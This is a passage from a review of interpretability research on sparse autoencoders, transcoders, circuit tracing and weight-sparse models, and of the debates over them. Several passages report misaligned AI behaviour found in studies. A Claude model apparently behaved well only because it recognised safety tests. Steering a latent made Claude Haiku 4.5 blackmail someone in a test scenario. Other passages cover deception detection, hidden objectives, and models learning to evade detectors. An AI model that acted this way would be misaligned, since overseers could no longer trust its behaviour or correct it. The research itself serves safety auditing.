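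They also disabled one latent and measured the effect on another. The graphs' ranking of these effects matched the measurements fairly well, with a correlation of 0.72. To compare whole models, they made the same change to the local replacement model and the original. One layer later, the effects pointed in similar directions, with a cosine similarity of about 0.8, but the differences grew considerably over further layers.

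The tests on individual graphs were easier to pass than they may appear. The researchers usually changed whole groups of latents and checked only whether other groups went up or down. They also tried each change at a range of layers and reported the layer with the largest effect. They call this validation very coarse.

The method fails on some prompts. Because it takes the attention patterns as given, it can't explain why the model attends to a particular token. When asked what year the Second World War ended, with three dates to choose from, Haiku picks option B. The graph traces this to a latent that marks option B as correct, but doesn't show how Haiku identified it as correct. In another case, Haiku refuses a request for malware disguised with scrambled spelling and capital letters. Nearly all the nodes on the scrambled words are error terms, so the method can't trace what led to the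 refusal.

Knowledge Atlas' *Circuit Tracing*, a page of notes on the research, reports that about 25% of prompts led to a satisfying insight. That figure is a subjective judgement, and it means the published examples were selected from the successes. Anthropic's *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (2025) says the graphs only partially reveal a model's steps. A 25% success rate is useful for research, since nobody could explain these prompts in such detail before, but it is far too low for an auditor who wants to rule out a dangerous mechanism.

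An auditor would also need an account that holds for every prompt. Transcoders offer one in principle, because the weights between latents don't change from prompt to prompt. Ameisen and colleagues found these weights hard to interpret because of interference. Millions of latents share the residual stream, so two latents can have a large weight between them that has no effect because they are never active together. When they examined a latent for naming games, many of its strongest connections had no clear relation to games. Weighting the connections by how often latents are active together made many more of them interpretable, but this weighting hides cases where one latent always keeps another inactive. The transcoder had separated the features well enough to trace single prompts, but superposition still obscured how they connect across prompts.

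### Correct outputs from the wrong mechanism

A transcoder could predict every MLP output accurately and still compute them differently from the MLP. *A Toy Model of Mechanistic (Un)Faithfulness* (Olah, 2025), an informal note with preliminary results, gives an example.

The model to be explained takes a list of numbers and returns their absolute values. For each number it computes

y = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x)

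and treats every number separately. A transcoder trained on random inputs finds this solution easily. Olah then made one input much more common than the others, a list p with 1 in the first three places and 0 elsewhere. With p making up 5% of the data, the transcoder learned an extra latent that responds only to p and produces all of p at once. The latents for the first three numbers changed so that they stayed silent on p.

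Both solutions give the right answer for p. But the faithful one needs three active latents and the memorised one needs only one, so the sparsity penalty favours memorising. Absorption occurs in SAEs for the same reason. The two solutions differ when the input changes slightly. Suppose the extra latent adds up the first three numbers and subtracts 2. For (1, 1, 1), its activity is 1 and the transcoder returns the correct output, (1, 1, 1). If the first number rises to 1.1, the model returns (1.1, 1, 1), but the latent's activity rises to 1.1 and the transcoder returns (1.1, 1.1, 1.1). Someone reading the transcoder would wrongly conclude that the three numbers affect one another and that the model had memorised p.

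Olah argues that the move from SAEs to transcoders made this problem more serious than researchers realised at the time. An SAE describes what the activations contain, and a poor choice of latents mostly makes the description harder to use. A transcoder is an account of how the model computes something, and that account can be false. A possible remedy is to train the transcoder to match the model's responses to small changes in the input as well as its outputs. In the toy example, this removed the memorised latent, though the latents for the first three numbers were still slightly off. Olah doesn't think matching these responses exactly would be desirable in a real model, because interference also affects how a layer responds to small changes.

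*Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits*, a 2026 follow-up, found a related fault in the design used for circuit tracing. In a toy model with known logical steps, the transcoder could replace a multi-step chain with a sum of one-step shortcuts without changing the outputs, and common sparsity penalties encouraged this. The paper also gives preliminary evidence from real language models, where cross-layer and ordinary transcoders sometimes suggested very different circuits for the same behaviour.

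Ameisen and colleagues had noticed a possible case themselves. On a prompt that pairs Zagreb with Croatia and leaves Copenhagen's country to be filled in, ordinary transcoders showed latents for Copenhagen and Denmark reinforcing one another over several layers. The cross-layer transcoder moved all the Copenhagen latents to the first layer, and the mutual reinforcement disappeared from the graph. If the original model does use this reinforcement, the shorter graph is easier to read but less accurate. It would also get a better replacement score, because shorter chains pass through fewer error terms. The cross-layer transcoder's higher score (0.61 versus 0.37) may therefore come partly from leaving out steps that the original model takes.

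### Circuit size in weight-sparse models

All these methods explain an ordinary model after training. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) at OpenAI instead trained models to have less superposition in the first place. Earlier attempts at this had limited how many neurons could be active, but the OpenAI team mainly limited the connections. After each training step, they set all but the largest weights in each matrix to zero, which left only about one weight in 1,000 nonzero in the sparsest models. Having so few connections per neuron makes it hard for the model to spread a concept over many places.

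"Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits" has no dictionary to evaluate, so it measures success by the size of the circuits. It uses 20 simple tasks about Python code, such as deciding whether a piece of text should end with a single or a double quotation mark. For each task, an algorithm removes as much of the model as it can while keeping the loss on the task at a fixed level, usually 0.15. Circuit size is the number of connections left, averaged over the tasks. When a sparse model and an ordinary one had the same loss on general Python code, the sparse model's circuits were about 16 times smaller.

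The circuit for quotation marks has 12 nodes and 9 connections. One neuron in the first layer detects an opening quotation mark of either kind, and another is positive for double marks and negative for single ones. A later attention head uses the first neuron to find the opening mark and copies the second neuron's value, which determines the closing mark. The circuit's main components have only 41 connections to the rest of the model, including the 9 that the circuit uses.

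A second circuit decides whether a list needs one closing bracket or two. It averages a signal for opening brackets over all the tokens so far, then checks whether the average is high enough. Two opening brackets among 8 tokens would give an average of 0.25, but two among 40 would give only 0.05, which is less than a single bracket among 8 (0.125). Gao and colleagues therefore predicted that the model would fail on long nested lists. It did, even without pruning, and so did ordinary models of similar ability. A successful prediction about new inputs is stronger evidence than a faithfulness score, because the researchers hadn't used those inputs to find the circuit.

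The main drawback is that, for a given total size, making the weights sparser produced a less capable model, though its circuits were smaller. Making the model larger with the same number of nonzero weights improved both capability and circuit size. But the team couldn't keep the circuits interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights. The team describes these models as extremely inefficient to train and run, and unlikely ever to match the most capable models. Comparing models at equal loss doesn't account for this inefficiency, since the ordinary model reaches the same loss with far less compute. Sparse weights also didn't remove superposition completely, and only some of the nodes in the circuits had a single meaning across general Python code.

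To apply the method to existing models, Gao and colleagues trained sparse models alongside ordinary ones, with "bridges" that translate between their activations. The results are preliminary. Each bridge is in effect an SAE whose latents are the sparse model's activations, so it too may not preserve the original computation.

A small circuit may also be a product of the pruning used to find it, because removing the right components from a large enough set can produce behaviour that the model never had. *weight sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful*, a replication from Anthropic's fellowship programme, trained sparse models on simple stories and confirmed that their circuits were usually smaller than an ordinary model's and looked interpretable. It then applied the pruning algorithm to a nonsense task, in which the next word should be "is" after a clause about a man and "when"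 after a clause about a woman. The algorithm found a circuit of about 30 nodes that was over 95% accurate. The sensible version of the task, choosing "he" or "she", needed about 10.

Another test used sentences such as "when Leo was at the store, Mia urged", where the next word should be "him". The replication searched for circuits using only sentences in which the two people had different genders, so a circuit could succeed by choosing the opposite of the second person's gender. In 77 successful runs, the algorithm often found this shortcut, which fails whenever both people have the same gender. The full model got 81% of the same-gender cases right, so it couldn't have been relying on the shortcut. Part of the problem was that the model rescales activations to a standard size, which amplified the few components remaining after pruning. Holding the rescaling at its original level made the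 circuits much larger, but didn't reliably make them more faithful.

These results count against circuit size as a criterion, but they don't refute the original study. The replication's author attributes them to the pruning, not the sparse training. The replication set the removed components to zero, while Gao and colleagues set them to their averages. Using zeros gave smaller circuits, but the replication's author suspects that averages would have been more faithful. Gao and colleagues had shown that removing their circuits severely damages performance, and they examined three of the circuits by hand. But the figure of 16 comes from all 20 tasks, and for most of them nobody has checked that the circuit works as the model does.

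*Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) takes a later approach that doesn't use pruning. It finds that a substantial fraction of the nonzero weights in sparse models each have a meaning of their own, far more than in ordinary models. The procedure could be useful for ordinary models, but only if researchers first find a way to divide those models' weights into similarly interpretable parts.

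## Why the same results supported both optimism and doubt

Researchers who accepted the same measurements often drew opposite conclusions. Some were judging different claims, and others disagreed about how good a dictionary needs to be. Three public disagreements, in 2023, 2024 and 2025, came from these differences.

### Why progress was hard to measure

The basic difficulty was that nobody had a list of a model's true features to check a dictionary against. A dictionary could look good and still be wrong. In the synthetic experiments, most SAE designs explained two thirds of the variance but found almost none of the features.

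People also used "solved" to mean five different claims, so a result about one could be mistaken for a result about another. Anthropic's dictionaries for Claude 3 Sonnet contained many clear latents, which is evidence of legibility, but even the largest dictionary lacked latents for many London boroughs.

Researchers made the problem worse by judging new SAE designs on reconstruction error and sparsity, the two things that SAE training already optimises. Curves plotting one against the other did not show the strengths that Matryoshka SAEs had on SAEBench. In December 2025, *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, by Google DeepMind's interpretability team, called the team's reliance on these curves a significant tactical error. The team had hoped that SAEs would give an interpretable representation of any activation, but felt that it had learned little about whether they could in the six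 months after *Towards Monosemanticity*, because nobody knew how low the error had to be or what a lower error would allow people to do.

Researchers tended to test strong baselines late, so people had time to form a favourable opinion before the comparison existed. For example, Kantamneni and colleagues first advised using SAE probes on small or badly labelled datasets, then withdrew that advice after comparing the probes with stronger baselines.

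Researchers also tended to choose tasks after they had the method, which Smith and colleagues compare to having a hammer and looking for a nail. Anthropic, for example, found a latent for the Golden Gate Bridge and then steered Claude with it. This shows what one can do with a concept that happens to be in the dictionary, but it doesn't show whether the same would work for a concept chosen in advance. Failures are also hard to interpret, since SAEs may lose on a task just because it suits them badly.

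### October 2023: "primarily an engineering problem"

Chris Olah, who co-wrote *Towards Monosemanticity* and led Anthropic's interpretability research, called superposition "primarily an engineering problem" when the paper came out in October 2023. A year earlier, superposition had been his main reason for fearing that mechanistic interpretability would reach a dead end. He added that the problem was still hard and that the fundamental risk had fallen but not disappeared.

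The evidence came from a one-layer model and mainly supported claims about legibility. The paper made much more cautious claims about coverage and correctness. Olah's statement was therefore a forecast that the same method would work on large models if people invested enough in it.

The sceptics answered in *How useful is mechanistic interpretability?*, a written debate soon afterwards. They welcomed the dictionary results but objected to how people used them. They agreed that someone could coherently admit that existing explanations of models were poor, blame superposition, and argue that fixing it would fix the explanations. But they said this position needed its own argument, because it no longer rested on the success of existing work.

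They also proposed judging an explanation by which weaker model has the same loss, much like the compute scale that Gao and colleagues later used. They roughly estimated that an explanation capturing less than 98% of GPT-4's improvement over guessing common words or word pairs would describe a model no better than GPT-3.5. Because such an explanation might leave out the abilities that make GPT-4 more dangerous than GPT-3.5, they wanted to capture about 99%.

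The defender in the debate doubted that anyone needed 99%. Models might contain a clear central structure surrounded by many small, messy rules of thumb, and understanding the structure could be enough. GPT-4 might also differ from GPT-3.5 mainly on a few tokens that one gets right and the other gets wrong, so a researcher could study those cases directly. But the defender conceded that listing every feature to rule out a deceptive one would probably need about 99.9%, and would have been surprised if an SAE reached the precision the sceptics wanted.

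Their disagreement about an attention head in GPT-2 Small shows how much their standards differed. The head mostly stops the model from repeating earlier words. Keeping only that behaviour accounted for 77% of the head's effect on the loss, and a more specific description of how the head does it accounted for 30 to 40%. The defender offered this as the best existing explanation of a model component across all kinds of text. The sceptics replied that 30 to 40% is not a complete explanation.

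The sceptics had a similar worry about neurons or latents that seem to detect French. A model has several of these, and they can't all have the same function. If each does something more specific, the label "French" leaves out much of what makes it useful to the model. They cited feature splitting in Anthropic's paper as support. The defender agreed, and used the French neuron only as evidence that models have more structure than random networks.

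Olah's forecast was partly right. Within eight months, Anthropic and OpenAI had trained SAEs on Claude 3 Sonnet and GPT-4, so the method did scale. In Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (July 2024), Olah wrote that researchers had made very significant progress on superposition, and he listed five further hurdles to understanding networks.

In the same update, Olah explained why coverage might never be complete. Anthropic's SAE had found about 13 million features, including some for San Francisco neighbourhoods. But Claude had also learned about small coffee shops and street intersections there, and each neighbourhood presumably has at least a hundred such places. This suggested that the model had at least a hundred times as many features as the SAE had found, most of them very rare. Olah compared the missing features to dark matter and thought that those below some frequency might be effectively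 impossible to find without a far more efficient method. He wasn't sure that such a method exists, so the remaining problem may not be only one of engineering.

### May 2024: Casper's ten predictions

On 5 May 2024, the AI safety researcher Stephen Casper published ten predictions about Anthropic's next SAE paper. *Scaling Monosemanticity* appeared on 21 May, and Casper scored the paper against his predictions the same day in *EIS XIII* (2024).

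| Prediction | Probability | Happened? |
|---|---|---|
| People inspect the text that activates latents and judge whether it makes sense | 99% | Yes |
| Researchers steer the model with hand-picked latents | 95% | Yes |
| A hand-picked example shows a useful type of task | 80% | Yes |
| Fine-tuning through an SAE beats methods such as LoRA | 20% | No |
| Running a model through its SAE removes unwanted abilities absent from the SAE's training data | 20% | No |
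| Researchers find and fix a harmful behaviour that was in the SAE's training data, and do so competitively | 25% | No |
| Researchers find and fix a new fault that wasn't in that data | 5% | No |
| High reconstruction error reveals unusual inputs, such as attempts to bypass safety training | 15% | No |
| Researchers train the model to withstand disturbances to its latents | 10% | No |
| Researchers make arbitrary edits that they didn't choose by looking at latents | 5% | No |

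Researchers had already done versions of the first three. Casper considered the other seven better tests of whether SAEs could compete with existing tools.

For a prediction with probability p, the paper's score rose by 1 − p if the event happened and fell by p if it didn't. The three successes added 0.01 + 0.05 + 0.20 = 0.26 and the seven failures subtracted 1.00, for a total of −0.74. Casper concluded that the paper had fallen short of his expectations, although he praised its experiments.

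The score of −0.74 is weaker evidence of disappointment than it seems, because it is well within the normal range for a forecaster whose probabilities are right. It equals the number of events that happened (3) minus the sum of the probabilities (3.74). If the events were independent, Casper's probabilities implied a one in three chance that none of the last seven would happen, and the actual combination of outcomes was the most likely one.

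The list is more informative than the score because it separates whether latents are clear and can change a model's output from whether they do a job better than other tools. The paper showed the first but barely tested the second.

Casper also accused Anthropic of overselling. He suspected that "safety washing", work that looks good for safety without improving it, might explain the company's approach to interpretability better than practical safety did. He pointed to a policy document in which the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz said that recent advances had "resolved" the problem of AI models being black boxes. The firm had used this claim to argue against safety rules in evidence to the British parliament and in a letter to the American president.

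Several people replied to his post:

- Cody Rushing and Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind, blamed Andreessen Horowitz for the false claim. Rushing noted that Olah had just told the *New York Times* that many challenges remained, even if "the thing that seemed scariest no longer seems like a roadblock".
- Chris Leong thought it important to know whether the method worked on large models, and pointed out that independent researchers couldn't run that experiment.
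- Ryan Greenblatt found the work useful but overrated. Testing for deception by listing features would, he thought, need far more precise results.
- Zack Davis asked why steering didn't count as a practical task.

Casper largely accepted the first point, but thought that headlines such as "Sparse autoencoders produce interpretable features for large models" encouraged the misunderstanding. He replied to Davis that Anthropic should have started from a fixed list of edits and compared SAEs with other ways of making them. AxBench later made a similar comparison, and prompting and fine-tuning did much better than SAEs.

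Another commenter, Aaron Scher, noticed that some text about dangerous AI activated Anthropic's latent for that subject only weakly. If a latent doesn't activate more strongly on more relevant text, it will be hard to set a threshold for an alarm. The latent may also miss relevant text altogether. Two months later, Anthropic had Claude rate 160,000 short texts for relevance to several concepts, then checked whether the matching latents were active. The latents didn't match the concepts perfectly. The researchers found some evidence that several latents together represent a broad topic, but couldn't say whether that explained all the gaps.

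Manifold's prediction market *Will at least 8 of Stephen Casper's 10 accomplishments for SAEs happen* resolved to no. Researchers had until late May 2025 to achieve them on a model about as good as Claude Sonnet. The result is only weak evidence against SAEs, because a yes required at least five of the seven harder items and only 18 people traded.

### March 2025: DeepMind lowers its priority

Smith and colleagues at Google DeepMind published their experiment on harmful requests in March 2025, and also announced that SAE research would become a lower priority. They had reasoned that if SAEs were ever going to help with ambitious goals, such as detecting a model that only pretends to be aligned, SAEs should already make something possible that wasn't before. They had therefore looked for a task that people outside interpretability would care about.

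The decision didn't rest on that experiment alone. Nanda gave three kinds of reason:

- SAEs had failed on several practical tasks. Besides the team's own probing result, there were the poor results on unlearning and steering by Farrell and Wu and their colleagues. Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, had also found that linear probes detected deceptive behaviour better than SAE probes did.
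- Researchers kept finding faults in SAEs, including absorption, missing features, and latents that fail to respond to relevant text.
- The few successes involved narrow or contrived tasks, or were about discovery.

No single failure was decisive, since the task could have been a bad choice. But Smith and colleagues argued that if SAEs were a major advance, it shouldn't be so hard to find tasks where they outperform other methods. The argument is reasonable, but the failures aren't fully independent. Detection, steering and unlearning all start from a known concept, so failing at all three is weaker evidence against SAEs than failing at three unrelated tasks would be.

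The team still expected SAEs to help investigate mysterious behaviour, and it praised Matryoshka SAEs for reducing absorption with a small change to training. It admitted that nobody could tell which faults were fundamental and which were fixable, and it advised people who stayed in the field to study those faults instead of pursuing better reconstruction.

Sam Marks, the Anthropic researcher who ran the audit for a hidden objective, disagreed with how the team interpreted the probing result. He argued that even a perfect dictionary, with nothing missing and every latent understandable, might not produce sparse probes that generalise better than dense ones. The experiment tested whether a classifier becomes more reliable when it depends on only a few sensible concepts. That might be false however good the SAE is, so he thought the result was stronger evidence about the limits of interpretability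 in general than about SAEs.

Nanda answered that detecting harmful intent is an important task, so it counts against SAEs if linear probes can do it and SAEs can't. He would have been satisfied if SAEs had come close. He took the size of the gap to mean that the SAEs had failed to find the right concepts, either because harmful intent isn't a true concept in the model or because the SAEs were bad.

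Nanda's two explanations have different consequences. If the model has no single feature for harmful intent, an SAE without one is correct, and Marks is right that the probing result doesn't count against it. If the feature exists and the SAE missed it, the result is evidence against both coverage and correctness. The gap alone doesn't show which explanation is right, and it was small for probes with five or more latents. Dense probes also did worse on the SAEs' reconstructions, which is better evidence against the SAEs because Marks's objection concerns only sparse probes. Nanda's argument about usefulness holds under either explanation, because someone who needs a detector should use the one that works.

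Marks separated two lessons that could be drawn when a simple method matches an SAE. One is that the SAE's success was less impressive than people had thought, and the other is that fewer tasks need interpretability than people had thought. He drew mostly the second lesson when semantic search worked well in his own auditing experiment, because the result showed that training data is easier to understand by ordinary means than he had realised. He also drew it from most cases where SAEs lost to linear probes, since using a probe purely as a classifier doesn't involve understanding the model.

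A DeepMind colleague of Nanda's then said that SAEs, like clustering algorithms, help people partly understand activations but won't reveal the true directions a model uses. Marks largely agreed and said he had always treated SAEs that way. He recognised that many others had hoped for a complete and accurate list of features that could rule out danger, and had good reason to be disappointed. He thought that if interpretability is ever going to be useful, rough interpretability should be useful already.

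They still disagreed about where the value would come from. Marks attributed only about 35% of it to finding unanticipated problems. He expected more from cases where people know about a problem but can't collect data that isolates it. In the test with professors and nurses, for example, a researcher can use latents to remove gender without any examples that separate it from profession. Deleting gendered words from the biographies also worked well. Marks accepted that this showed the task was easier than he had thought, but still believed that harder versions would need interpretability. Another commenter doubted that such cases would arise often if people put as much effort into collecting data as into interpretability.

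Not everyone followed DeepMind. In *The Sparse Autoencoders bubble has popped, but they are still promising*, agarriga argued that the turn against SAEs was an overcorrection. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, was more optimistic. In *The Urgency of Interpretability*, published the month after DeepMind's decision, he wrote that researchers were "on the verge of cracking interpretability in a big way". He based this mainly on circuit tracing and the auditing experiment. Anthropic aimed to reliably detect most problems in models by 2027.

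### Two readings of each result

The table sets out how people could read eight of the main results, with the claim that each reading is about in brackets.

| Result | Hopeful reading | Doubtful reading |
|---|---|---|
| Language models can explain most SAE latents that have enough examples to score | SAEs divide activations into units that people can understand (legibility) | Latents from random models are also easy to explain, so the scores don't show what a model has learned (correctness) |
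| GPT-4 recovers 98% of the loss when it runs on SAE reconstructions | The SAE captures nearly everything that matters (coverage) | GPT-4 becomes only as good as a model trained with a tenth of the compute (coverage) |
| Larger dictionaries contain rarer concepts | More compute will find the rest (coverage) | Part of the error hasn't shrunk, and the rarest features may be out of reach (coverage) |
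| Strengthening a latent can change what a model writes | The latent affects how the model produces its output (computation) | Prompting usually makes the same change better (usefulness) |
| Dense probes detect harmful requests better than SAE probes | The model may have no single feature for harmful intent, so the SAE could still be right (correctness) | People should use the tool that works (usefulness) |
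| SAEs with some random parts score close to trained ones | Only trained SAEs do well on every metric, so training finds something real (correctness) | High scores on these metrics don't show that latents are features (correctness) |
| Three teams found a hidden objective with help from SAEs | SAEs help people discover what they weren't looking for (usefulness) | Searching the training data was a strong alternative (usefulness) |
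| Circuit tracing gave insight into about a quarter of prompts | Researchers can explain some of a commercial model's answers in detail (computation) | A safety audit also needs to cover the other three quarters (computation) |

Both readings can be true when they are about different claims. Latents can be easy to explain without being what the model learned, and a latent can affect a model's output even if a prompt would control that output better. People who argue about the steering results without saying which claim they mean may not actually disagree. Marks and Nanda's dispute over probing is mostly of this kind, since Marks was defending the SAE as a description of the model and Nanda was judging it as a tool.

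The disagreement over the results on SAEs with random parts is milder. Both readings are about correctness, but both can be true, because trained SAEs could have learned some real features even if the usual scores can't prove it. A similar exchange followed the finding that SAEs for random models get good interpretability scores. In the forum thread *Can somebody ELI5 how much I should update on the recent SAE*, one commenter pointed out that Anthropic had already used SAEs on random models as a control in 2023. They had also found a latent in a trained model that tracks a token's position, which they said an SAE for a random model wouldn't contain.

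Other disagreements remain even after everyone has specified the claim, such as how much coverage is enough. Amodei wrote that Anthropic had found over 30 million features in Claude 3 Sonnet and that even a small model might contain a billion or more. By his own figures, the dictionary covered at most 3% of the features. His count also appears to include dead latents, which Olah's figure of 13 million leaves out. Amodei called the result significant progress, but someone who wants to rule out a deceptive feature could call it a failure. People can accept the same facts and still disagree because some want leads to investigate and others want a guarantee that nothing is missing.

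Researchers also don't know what the missing part consists of, or whether a model has one true list of features. If the missing part consists of rare features, a more efficient method could find them, but no SAE can list what a model doesn't store as directions. Even critics think SAEs are useful for discovery, but few studies have compared them on this with simpler methods, such as reading a model's written reasoning or searching its training data.

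### Where the laboratories stood in late 2025 and 2026

By December 2025, Google DeepMind's team had given up complete reverse-engineering as its main goal. It now starts with the simplest methods, such as prompts, probes and reading what a model writes as it reasons, and tries complicated ones only when those fail. The team describes SAEs as a powerful tool for discovery, but advises anyone who already knows what they want to study to build a dataset for it. Earlier in 2025, Nanda had called himself "a big convert to probes" in an interview with the careers organisation 80,000 Hours.

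The DeepMind team's main example came from Anthropic. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had scored 0% for misaligned behaviour on a set of safety tests, apparently because it could tell that they were tests. When researchers subtracted a direction for awareness of being tested, the rate rose to about 8%. They got the best direction from a single pair of contrasting prompts, and SAEs did no better. A year earlier, DeepMind's team would have expected SAEs to produce a better one. The team also cited Nguyen and colleagues, who found SAEs better for detecting personal information, though they did worse when all the text was in English.

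DeepMind's team hasn't abandoned dictionaries, and it released Gemma Scope 2 the same month. But it says the dictionaries' reconstruction error "shows no signs of going away", and it wants people to judge even ambitious research by its results on practical tasks.

Anthropic still uses dictionaries in its safety work. Its *Circuits Updates* (June 2026) called SAEs "a valuable tool" for studying important safety behaviours. Anthropic's researchers typically start from a conversation in which a model did something worrying and look for the latents that were active. They then use those latents to monitor other conversations or to trace what caused the behaviour.

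The same update describes two practical problems. An SAE processes one token at a time, so a 500-token answer with 100 active latents per token produces 50,000 activations to examine, and many of those latents respond only to grammar or particular words. A team in Anthropic's fellowship programme therefore averaged the activations over each conversation turn and trained an SAE on the averages. In one test, a model gave 95 as the highest number below 100 without a 9 in it. The ordinary SAE's most active latents were about numbers and arithmetic, while the new SAE's most active latent was about wrong answers to number puzzles. A language model judge preferred the new SAE's description of a turn 77% of the time. But when the judge had to pick the right turn from ten, it succeeded 74% of the time with the new SAE and 95% with the ordinary one, whose latents are often tied to specific words.

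A month earlier, Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2026) had reported a problem with legibility. When asked the colour of grass, a model activated two latents that both seemed to be about green, judging by the text that activated them and the words they promoted. Suppressing one changed the answer to red, but suppressing the other had no effect. The second latent connected to latents for the numerical codes programmers use for colours. When the question was about green's code, suppressing that second latent changed the answer to the code for blue.

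The researchers then tested Claude on ten deliberately hard groups of latents. The latents in each group looked alike, but only one affected the answer to a given prompt, and Claude had to rank them by how likely they were to do so. On a scale where 0 is perfect and random ranking averages 0.5, Claude scored 0.446 with the usual descriptions, hardly better than guessing, and 0.355 when it was also shown which later latents each one connects to. The method also helped in an audit, where the researchers found several latents related to desperation. Only one had connections that suggested acting on desperation. Strengthening it made Claude Haiku 4.5 blackmail someone in a test scenario, while strengthening the others did not.

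OpenAI's published work moved towards training models that are easier to understand from the start. *Understanding neural networks through sparse circuits* presents this as a complement to analysing ordinary models and calls it a very ambitious bet. In December 2025, Leo Gao defended the goal of fully understanding neural networks in *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability*. Gao had led OpenAI's work on large SAEs and sparse models, but he was speaking only for himself.

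Gao thinks researchers already have ways to measure progress. One strict test, which Bricken and colleagues had described, is to run the model on activations predicted from written explanations. He writes that every existing method scores exactly zero on the strictest tests, so the field can advance by passing gradually harder ones. He sees the obstacle as social, because a paper that meets a higher standard with an unremarkable result gets little credit. As evidence of progress, he points out that the circuit for the sentences about Mary and John had over two dozen attention heads, while circuits for behaviours of similar complexity in sparse models had about half a dozen neurons and attention channels. He acknowledges that the comparison is imperfect because his team trained new models instead of explaining an existing one.

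One commenter replying to Gao questioned whether full understanding is possible even in principle. The commenter argued that a model that has learned about the world contains too much of its detail for any person to hold a complete explanation in mind. Answering even one question with certainty would require showing that nothing elsewhere in the model changes the answer. If Gao would settle for answers that are only more reliable than those from other methods, the commenter saw little difference between his programme and DeepMind's. Another commenter defended the ambitious goal, arguing that a deeper understanding might be harder to evade than simple detectors, which can lose their value once developers train against them because a model may learn to hide what they detect.
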